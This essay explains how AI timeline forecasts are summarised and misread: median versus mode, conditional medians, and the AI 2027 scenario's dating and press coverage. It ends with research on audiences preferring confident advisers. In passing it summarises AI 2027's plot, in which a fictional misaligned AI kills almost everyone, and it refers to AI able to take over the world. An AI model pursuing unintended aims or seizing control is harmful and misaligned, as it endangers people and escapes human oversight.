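# The pressure to name a single date in AI timeline forecasts, and how to read and weigh the dates that result

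## What a forecast date means

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and interested amateurs all make them. They answer surveys, bet on prediction markets, enter probabilities on forecasting websites, or build mathematical models that extend trends in computing power and software until they cross a chosen threshold. People plan around these forecasts. Ministries and people choosing a degree have reason to act differently if they expect machines to do most office work within three years rather than thirty.

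Careful forecasters usually spread their belief over many possible years, but the legislators, journalists and ordinary readers who ask them usually want one year. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who once made forecasts for OpenAI and now leads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he would guess "about 50% chance by end of 2028" for AI companies automating their own research. Seven weeks later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for the news site Defense One, that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours wrote *Shrinking AGI timelines* for non-experts who would like an expert to tell them the date, and answered that no such expert exists.

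The senators heard a year given even odds, while readers of Defense One saw the early end of a range. The two dates also refer to different events, the automation of AI research and superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at nearly everything. The gap between 2028 and 2027 therefore doesn't show that the experts disagreed by a year.

### Which event the date belongs to

A forecast date for AI is harder to interpret than one for an eclipse, because people don't agree on what would count as the event. Forecasters' most common label is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, and no instrument will register the day it appears. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers climbing towards it pass through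 haze and then mist, and can disagree about whether they are inside it yet, but eventually they are clearly above it. The idea of the cloud is useful when they plan the route, because they know to rope themselves together, but it is much less useful at the edge. Ord thinks AI may have reached that edge. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems already count as AGI, and although Ord would set the bar higher, he accepts that the matter is debatable.

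Some forecasters get around this by naming narrower events, but they name different ones, so their dates vary. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts several events in sequence, from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Its members have since revised the dates, including in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts when AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development. Ord picks the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about two events, high-level machine intelligence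 (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Event | What counts as arrival | Date | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | November 2027 | Kokotajlo's median, August 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI makes all human AI researchers obsolete | "Likely" during 2027 | Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026 |
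| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026 |
| 99% automation of AI research and development | AI does more than 99% of the work | Late 2032 | METR, median, February 2026 |
| Transformative AI | AI could take over the world, and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | Ord, median, 2026 |
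| HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Surveyed AI researchers, median, 2023 |
| FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | Surveyed AI researchers, median, 2023 |

This spread comes partly from disagreement between people and partly from the months that separate the forecasts, but the last two rows come from one survey and still differ by 69 years. 80,000 Hours finds that gap hard to explain, since an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. It guesses that some respondents imagined people keeping a few jobs that machines could do better, such as the priesthood, or did not think the questions through.

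The wording of a milestone can determine whether a forecast has a date for it at all. In METR's model, the automated share of research approaches 100% but by design never reaches it, so the model gives a date for 99% automation but none for full automation.

Forecasters may also disagree mainly about the time between two milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made their November forecasts after METR reported that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepted METR's findings but rejected the conclusion. He points out that people with long timelines often argue that a superhuman AI researcher would still lack things it could collect only slowly, such as data from fields outside AI. Evidence that AI research is speeding up does not weaken that argument. Two people could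 agree on the month AI research becomes automated and still differ by many years about when machines will match experts in medicine or law. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, adds events that have no capability test, such as the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### The distribution and its summaries

Once the event is fixed, let T stand for the number of years from now until it happens. A forecaster who is unsure of T can still say how probable each value is, and the full set of those judgements is a probability distribution. Two functions describe it. The cumulative probability is the chance that the event has happened by time t:

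F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

F(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t, starts at zero and rises as t grows. The density f(t) is the slope of F and shows how the probability is spread over individual years. The chance that the event falls between times a and b is F(b) − F(a), the area under f between those times.

A reader can pick a year and look up the chance in F, or pick a chance and look up the year. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, presents an older forecast of transformative AI both ways. The forecast uses the computation that produced intelligence in nature to estimate how much AI would need. It gives a chance of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The chance reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052, and 90% sometime after 2100. A headline could take either "8% by 2030" or "2052" from this forecast, and most readers would see the two as opposite opinions.

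The usual summaries all come from these functions.

- The median is the time m at which F(m) = 0.5. The forecaster thinks the event as likely to come before m as after it.
- The mode is the time at which f(t) is highest, in other words the single most likely year. Nothing in the definition requires the event to be likely by then.
- The mean is the average of all the possible times, each weighted by its probability: E[T] = ∫ t·f(t) dt, taken from zero to infinity. Remote possibilities pull hard on it. A 5% chance of a 200-year wait adds ten years to the mean and barely moves the median.
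- The 80% interval runs from t₁₀ to t₉₀, where F(t₁₀) = 0.1 and F(t₉₀) = 0.9. The forecaster gives one chance in ten to an earlier date and one in ten to a later one.

The median, mode and mean coincide in a symmetrical bell curve, but AI timeline forecasts are lopsided, so readers need to know which of the three a date refers to. The event cannot arrive in the past, which limits the early side of the distribution, while the late side extends for decades. The AI Futures Project gives a further reason for this long right tail. Its members expect growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow over time. If AI needs more of both than they think, each extra increment will take longer to accumulate, so the same uncertainty about the requirement spreads over more calendar years.

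### A worked example

The lognormal distribution is a standard way to draw a curve of this shape. It assumes that the logarithm of T follows the bell curve, so that errors multiply: being wrong by a factor of two is equally likely in either direction. Two numbers fix it, the median M and a spread σ (sigma). Its density is

f(t) = exp(−(ln t − ln M)² / 2σ²) / (t·σ·√(2π))

The summaries follow from the formula:

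- mode = M·e^(−σ²)
- mean = M·e^(σ²/2)
- 80% interval = M·e^(−1.28σ) to M·e^(1.28σ)

The t in the denominator of the lognormal density gives early years more weight, so the mode always comes before the median M. Setting the slope of the density to zero puts the peak at ln t = ln M − σ². The mean falls after the median because of the long right tail.

A lognormal forecast with a median of 10 years and σ = 1 has a mode of about 3.7 years (10/2.718), a mean of about 16.5 years (10 × 1.649), and an 80% interval from about 2.8 to 36 years. The forecaster can truthfully tell one reporter that the most likely moment is about 4 years away, another that the event has even odds of happening within 10 years, and a third that they expect to wait about 16.5 years on average. The forecast gives the event about a 16% chance of happening by the first date, 50% by the second, and 69% by the third.

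Sigma controls how badly the three numbers come apart. With the median held at 10 years:

| σ | Mode | Mean | 80% interval | Chance by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 years | 11.3 years | 5.3 to 19 years | 31% |
| 1 | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 2.8 to 36 years | 16% |
| 1.5 | 1.1 years | 30.8 years | 1.5 to 68 years | 7% |

In the last row, the most likely date falls before the 80% interval begins. All three forecasters would give the same median, so someone who collected only medians would record them as agreeing.

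There is also little probability close to any of the quotable numbers. In the σ = 1 forecast, the event has a 13% chance of falling between 3 and 5 years from now and an 8% chance of falling between 9 and 11 years from now. A reader who takes "ten years" to mean "ten years, give or take one" is therefore crediting the forecaster with a prediction that the forecaster thinks is more than 90% likely to be wrong.

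A forecast date also moves as time passes. Suppose the ten years go by without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else. Half of the original probability is now ruled out, so the new median is where the original curve reached 75%, 19.6 years from the start. The forecaster now says "about ten more years". The original distribution implied this, though to an audience it looks like a failed prediction followed by an excuse. In practice, other news would arrive in the meantime and might well change the forecast, so a date that keeps receding doesn't by itself show whether the forecaster is reasoning well.

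### Kokotajlo's distribution of early 2026

The same is true of real forecasts. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, and much of the public thinks of him as the man who predicted 2027. Ord reproduces the distribution Kokotajlo published in early 2026 for TED-AI. Its mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by then. Its median was 2030 (December 2030, according to the forecast history in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). Its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The cumulative probability had already reached 10% in 2027, so even the most likely year, 2028, had at most about a 17% chance.

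The median was four years away, and Ord expects almost everyone to hear "4 years" as roughly "between 3 and 5 years". He cites no study of this, so it is an experienced writer's judgement. Ord also splits the distribution by US presidential term: a 28% chance that TED-AI would arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. The period 3 to 5 years away falls within the next term. An official who heard "4 years" that way would therefore have planned for a period that had at most a 35% chance on Kokotajlo's probabilities.

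Comparing different summaries of a forecast over time can also be misleading. The AI Futures Project published its clarification partly because several news outlets had compared its old most likely year (the mode) with a newer median and reported the difference as a change of view. A forecaster's mode is usually earlier than the median, so this comparison shows a delay even when the forecaster's view has not changed.

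A forecast date is hard to use without the month in which the forecaster gave it. The early-2026 distribution is already out of date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The early-2026 distribution had put it somewhere between 10% and 27%.

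Medians can hide both where forecasters disagree and how much. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each published 10%, 50% and 90% dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo gave January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Halstead gave January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050. Lifland gave June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The 10% dates are within five months of each other and the medians within about two years, but the 90% dates span four decades. All three give at least a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, but they disagree about how long it could plausibly take if it doesn't arrive that soon.

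### Medians with a condition attached

Some forecasts allow that the event may never happen. The curve F then levels off at p, the forecast probability that the event ever happens, which is below 1, and "the median" can mean two different dates. The conditional median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, assuming it happens eventually, and it solves F(m) = p/2. The unconditional median drops that assumption and solves F(m) = 0.5.

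The lognormal in the earlier example might describe the wait only if the event happens at all. The conditional median is then 10 years, however likely the forecaster thinks "never" is. The unconditional median is 13.8 years if the event has an 80% chance of ever happening, and 26 years if it has a 60% chance. At 50% or below there is no unconditional median, because no year is late enough for the event to have a 50% chance of happening by then. A forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen can still correctly say "my median is ten years" if they state the condition, but people who quote the forecast tend to drop it. Any chance of "never", however small, makes the unconditional mean infinite.

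An older model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson shows the effect at a smaller scale. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of the model's results, summarizes many runs, each with a different random draw of the uncertain inputs. AI automated the whole economy before 2100 in 89% of the runs. The median year for this was 2043 over all runs and about 2041 among the runs that got there before 2100, though I interpolated the second figure from others on the page. The page also gives a mean of 2051, but that depends on how the calculation treated runs with no arrival before 2100. Either counting them as 2100 or leaving them out would make the mean too early.

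Forecasters attach other conditions too. In August 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for non-technical delays, but they had hardly thought about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They settled on forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The November dates are similarly conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

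Forecasting what is technically possible, assuming no slowdown, is defensible because it shows a government how much time it would have if it did nothing. The resulting dates are earlier than the ones forecasters actually expect, unless they see no chance of a slowdown. The assumption matters most to officials, who are among the people able to cause one.

### Median inputs and median outputs

Many published dates come from models, and modellers can calculate a "median" date in two ways. They can draw the uncertain inputs at random thousands of times, run the model on each draw and take the median of the resulting dates. Or they can set every input to its own median and run the model once, which is quicker and easier to explain. The AI Futures Project lists the result of the second method as a separate statistic, "arrival date with median parameters", and warns that it sometimes differs significantly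 from the median of the random runs.

In a simple model from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, a single run starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that the uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

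Changing only the first guess moves the date. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggested an uplift of 4, which by the same arithmetic gives September 2027, eight months before the original date. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, which gives the spring of 2030, about two years after the original date. Uncertainty about this one present-day number can therefore move the forecast later by more than it can move it earlier.

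When a forecast has one uncertain input, and the date always moves in the same direction as that input rises, the median input gives the median date. This may not hold when a model combines several uncertain inputs. Suppose a milestone requires two stages, one after the other, and each stage has the same chance, about 13%, of finishing in any year in which it is still unfinished. Each stage then has a median length of five years. Adding the medians gives ten years, but the true median of the total is 12.1 years, because a stage can finish at most five years before its median but can run past it by any amount. Adding the most likely lengths gives a much larger error. Each stage is more likely to finish at the very start than at any later moment, so the most likely lengths add up to zero, while the most likely total is about 7 years. Anyone who builds a story of the future by asking at each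 step what will most likely happen next, and then adding up the time, can make the same error.

The size of the gap varies between serious models. One extrapolation in the November update by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gives July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on whether the calculation accounts for uncertainty in the inputs. By contrast, a METR researcher who examined the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model found that one parameter, which sets whether progress on longer coding tasks speeds up or slows down, could shift the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A run that uses only the middle value of such a parameter shows little of the range of dates the modeller thinks possible.

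Even the full set of runs may not match what the modeller believes. The AI Futures Project distinguishes its model's output from its members' all-things-considered views, which also account for factors the model leaves out. In December 2025 the model, run with Lifland's inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland's own estimate was mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not yet found and because it ignored possible shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

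## How the AI 2027 scenario came to be read as a dated prediction

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025 that narrates the coming years of AI development month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that code well enough to speed up its own research. Progress accelerates rapidly during 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing, and AI with aims its makers never intended kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down for a few months and keep control. Nine months after publication, newspapers reported that the lead author had moved his forecast to a later date. The forecast had moved by much less than they reported, and before the end of 2026 it had moved earlier again.

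### Why the story kept 2027

Lifland recalls in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The year came from Kokotajlo. His median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, according to the history of his forecasts that the AI Futures Project later compiled.

The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Changing the dates in a story written this way takes a lot of work, and in February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He said this was mainly because of a method that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing, which estimates when AI will master a set of research-coding tests and then how long it will take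 to close the remaining gaps to real work.

Kokotajlo wrote in the comments under Mowshowitz's post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that the team considered moving the scenario back a year but decided against it, because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time and would not have changed what the story implied. The title kept 2027, which had been Kokotajlo's median when drafting began but was only his mode by publication.

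The AI 2027 team wrote in their first footnote that their median dates were somewhat later than the story's and that the story showed something like their mode, but they did not give the later dates. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's drafts to make them more readable, was blunter in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On whether the team really expected things to move this fast, he wrote "Sort of no". He said they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves a four in five chance that events go more slowly.

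Alexander's description is consistent with the footnote, because a mode can come well before the median. But readers had to know that to reconcile the two. On the front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues also called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

The events in the story are less likely than its date. On AXRP, Lifland explained that a writer who picks the most likely development for every month ends up with a future in which nothing shocking happens. If some drastic event has a 3% chance each month, leaving it out is the right guess for any single month, but the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 is 63%. The team tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises. The team also had to choose a goal for their fictional AI, and he recalls giving the one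 they chose perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

### The models behind the story

The team published research supplements with the story, including a timelines forecast based on a simulation. Many readers assumed that the simulation had produced the 2027 date. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post reported that most people he had talked to outside AI research were "extremely surprised" to learn that it hadn't. Another, who had followed the drafting, thought of the model as a rough check that the story wasn't crazy. Kokotajlo thought this was closer to the truth but undersold the modelling, which had helped push his median to 2028. He also said that if the results had convinced him 2027 was implausible, the team would have rewritten the scenario. A team member estimated that the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the story.

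In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that model. Part of it extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems, METR's measure of the longest tasks they can complete at a given success rate, where the length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. The model started from 15 minutes at 80% success, with the horizon doubling in 4.5 months. On one of its two main curves, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings, in months, is

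t(n) = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Because t(n) stays below 45 months for every n, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years wherever it starts. Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching that threshold from 15 minutes takes about 16.3 doublings, or 37 months on this curve. If AI in 2025 could only have managed tasks of 15 nanoseconds, it would have needed about 36 more doublings, but the curve would have delayed the superhuman coder by only eight months. With a steady 4.5-month doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years.

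The forecasters gave the accelerating curve a little under half the weight, so it only partly determined the forecast. A Reddit user ran the simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds and, according to titotal, got a median of 2035 and a most likely date still in mid-2026. titotal also objected that the 10% figure had no stated uncertainty, that the arguments for it were thin, and that the team had promoted the work on social media with a graph that did not show a typical run of the model.

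Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted the point about the graph, dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They kept the idea of acceleration because they thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They mainly disagreed with titotal about whether a forecaster should model an effect when there is hardly any data to estimate it. titotal distrusted the result because there was so little data. Lifland thought that a model restricted to well-measured factors would leave out some that matter a great deal, and that publishing a flawed model gives others something to improve.

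titotal's arithmetic is right, and it means that this part of the model was poor evidence for any particular year. It doesn't make 2027 implausible, because the forecasters had other reasons for taking that year seriously. The criticism also had consequences. In July 2025 Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, and he gave corrections to the model as one of the causes. On AXRP he credited another reader, Peter Johnson, with finding problems before titotal did.

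### The reported delay

Kokotajlo kept pushing back his own median for AGI during 2025, to the end of 2029 in August and "around 2030" in November. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that had contributed to the timelines forecast, collected the authors' new statements that year and warned that it was not completely clear which event each statement referred to.

Kokotajlo gave the November figure in a post on X, where he wrote that events seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience and a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, took this as a retraction in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold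 a bill of goods". Marcus added that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was".

Kokotajlo's forecast did not support that. Marcus was right that a median around 2030 implies AGI will probably not arrive before 2030, but Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution still gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving during Trump's term. On 22 November, AI 2027 added a note to its front page explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

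The team released its new AI Futures Model on 31 December, and press reports followed in January. The Guardian said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story said the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and it gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described "about a three-year delay" and gave the same date.

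The AI Futures Project published a correction on 27 January 2026 that sorted the mistakes into three kinds. One, which it attributed to the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror, was implying that the authors had been confident of 2027. In the Guardian's case, this is partly a matter of emphasis. Its article, as printed in the Irish Examiner, does mention that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a longer wait, but only after the headline and several paragraphs about a delay.

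A more serious mistake was comparing the old mode with the new model's result when every input was set to its median. The authors called this wrong "but tricky", because they had not made their old medians or their new mode easy to find. Comparing like with like still shows a delay, but a smaller one.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
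| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
| Newspapers' dates for superintelligence | End of 2027 | 2034 | More than 6 years |

The team also objected that reporters had mistaken Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's. The model's website defaulted to Lifland's median parameters because he was the first author, and a note at the top left identified them as his. Reporters from the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror still presented the output as Kokotajlo's view. The team then changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters. Lifland explained on AXRP that Kokotajlo is better known.

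### The forecast turns around

The January stories were soon out of date. On 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

The forecasts moved earlier partly because of new measurements. METR had revised its time-horizon tests, and newly evaluated models, including Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what an Automated Coder would need to do. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower that to one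 year. At a steady four-month doubling time, this change alone makes his date about six months earlier, a good part of the total shift.

In August the team described its timelines as only slightly shorter, though Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved another seven months or so, to November 2027. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was mostly about method. The team had previously used METR's time horizons to model when coding would be automated, but admitted that nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would. They added two alternatives, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all three set the same threshold in the same model, with inputs chosen by the same people.

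By then Kokotajlo's forecast date for automated coding was less than a year later than in the story, where AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027. The team also estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the story. In November, they moved their dates earlier again after the METR findings on research at Anthropic.

### How 2034 outlived the forecast

The 2034 figure, which kept circulating, almost certainly began as the date the model's website showed for superintelligence with Lifland's parameters. Lifland's own median was later, about 2036, when he spoke to AXRP. The January newspaper stories attributed the 2034 date to Kokotajlo, and the trade publication TechCentral.ie then repeated that he and his colleagues had pushed the expected arrival of superintelligence to 2034.

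*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on the website Auton AI News on 12 October 2026, reported that Kokotajlo had in January revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both years were wrong. His median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and in January it moved to December 2030. The article presented a date for superintelligence as a date for AGI, and the output of one model run as Kokotajlo's median.

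The story was also nine months out of date. Twelve days earlier, Kokotajlo had told the Senate subcommittee that he saw an even chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. The correction had been public for more than eight months. Anyone relying on the October article would have counted Kokotajlo among the forecasters moving their dates later, though he had been moving his earlier since the spring.

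### Misreading or invitation

The authors say the press misread a hedged work. They had put the mode in a footnote, Alexander had discussed it at length in his launch post, and Kokotajlo says he explained the difference between his median and his mode to Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist. "I didn't expect people to make such a big deal of this", he wrote under Mowshowitz's post. The label on the model's website, which reporters could have read, also supports their account.

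But readers had fixed on the year long before anyone reported a delay. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* read the title as a question about a date, which is easy to do when a title consists of a subject and a year. Lifland accepts that the name helped to focus people on timelines more than the team had anticipated, but he still thinks the effect was good overall because many people came to take a fast arrival seriously. The team chose the title after an internal survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He has since said that only the third would have been better than the name they used. When a reader urged him to rename the scenario, he thought it would be an expensive way to repeat what the team had been saying from the start, but he conceded that they might have to.

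The scenario's narrative form also encouraged this reading. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025), Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" that persuaded readers through thriller techniques. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who used a description of a woman named Linda to show that people misjudge probabilities when a description is vivid. Each added detail makes a story less probable, yet readers tend to find it more convincing. Marcus called the timelines supplement thoughtful but noted that only one of its three forecasts gave superhuman coding even odds by 2027. He thought the supplement showed at most that such AI could arrive that year.

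His attempt to estimate the scenario's probability is less persuasive. He imagined eight necessary steps, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. That is the chance of one exact path under invented odds. The chance that superhuman AI arrives in 2027 is the total across every path that leads there, including those nobody has written down. But his observation that a single late step delays everything after it is relevant to the date.

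The supplements made the year look more calculated than it was. titotal, who knew that none of the authors had 2027 as a median, suspected that the scenario spread because it combined a gripping story with apparently rigorous research. In his reply to the critique, Lifland agreed that the timelines forecast lacked a prominent warning that it depended on intuitive choices of inputs. He was reluctant to add one because he feared that readers outside his community would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, and he acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning.

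Reporters attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo and presented a superintelligence date as an AGI date. The authors were more responsible for the belief that they had predicted 2027, because they put the year in the title and the qualification in a footnote. Krishnan's reported anger fits this explanation, since by Marcus's account the White House was taking its cues on AI from podcasts, where a footnote is easily left out.

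In November 2026, the AI Futures Project titled its new update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the update gave TED-AI only roughly even odds of arriving before 2028.

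## Why audiences ask for one date and forecasters give it

Lifland hesitated to put a prominent warning on the AI 2027 timelines forecast because he feared that readers would then dismiss it. Many experts share his worry that audiences only listen to people who sound sure. Psychologists have tested whether audiences prefer confident advice, using stock tips, ball games and unemployment figures, and economists have worked out how such a preference affects professional forecasters. These studies did not involve AI timelines, and some of their results apply to timelines better than others.

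### Whether listeners reward certainty

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stocks he rated at 70% rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them his confidence also affected how much they thought he knew. Price and Stone called this shortcut the confidence heuristic.

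Advisers who compete for clients learn to exploit the preference for confidence. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a 2009 *New Scientist* report reposted on the investment blog Crossing Wall Street, describes an experiment by the psychologist Don Moore. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became increasingly precise as the game went on. The answers stopped becoming more precise when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

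Radzevick and Moore (2011) reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* that advisers were overconfident even without rivals, that overconfidence helped them sell their advice, and that competition made them more overconfident. This held even when some advisers were better than others. When *New Scientist* asked Moore what an honest scientific adviser should do about this, he replied, "I'm not sure that I have a great answer".

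The effect of an adviser's confidence depends on whether the audience can check the advice. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, gave 184 people, mostly students, the same weight-guessing task with an adviser who was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure, and who was either right or wrong about the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph. Confidence helped the accurate adviser, but participants gave low credibility ratings to the adviser who was confident and wrong. In a second study, where feedback was withheld or costly, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's past results when that adviser sounded more confident.

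AI timelines are closer to the second study than the first. Nobody can check in 2026 whether AGI will arrive by 2029, and anyone who looks up a forecaster's old dates has to work out which event and statistic each one referred to. If the result carries over, a confidently stated date will have the most influence when the forecaster's record is hardest to check.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice, which earlier research had tended to mix. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events such as ball games after receiving advice. Some advisers lacked confidence, saying "I am not sure" before picking the Chicago Cubs to win. Others confidently gave an uncertain forecast, such as a 57 percent chance that the Cubs would win or a combined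 score between 197 and 217 points (examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020). Participants marked down advisers who said they weren't sure, but not those who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose between advisers, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain. However, they disliked hearing "probably" from an otherwise confident adviser.

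People may approve of advice and still ignore it, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people followed it. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made their own predictions and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only the guess, for instance that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose which prediction to submit for a cash bonus. In all but one study, people who saw the interval followed the advice at least slightly more often, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This held whether or not the advice was good and whether or not people knew the adviser's record.

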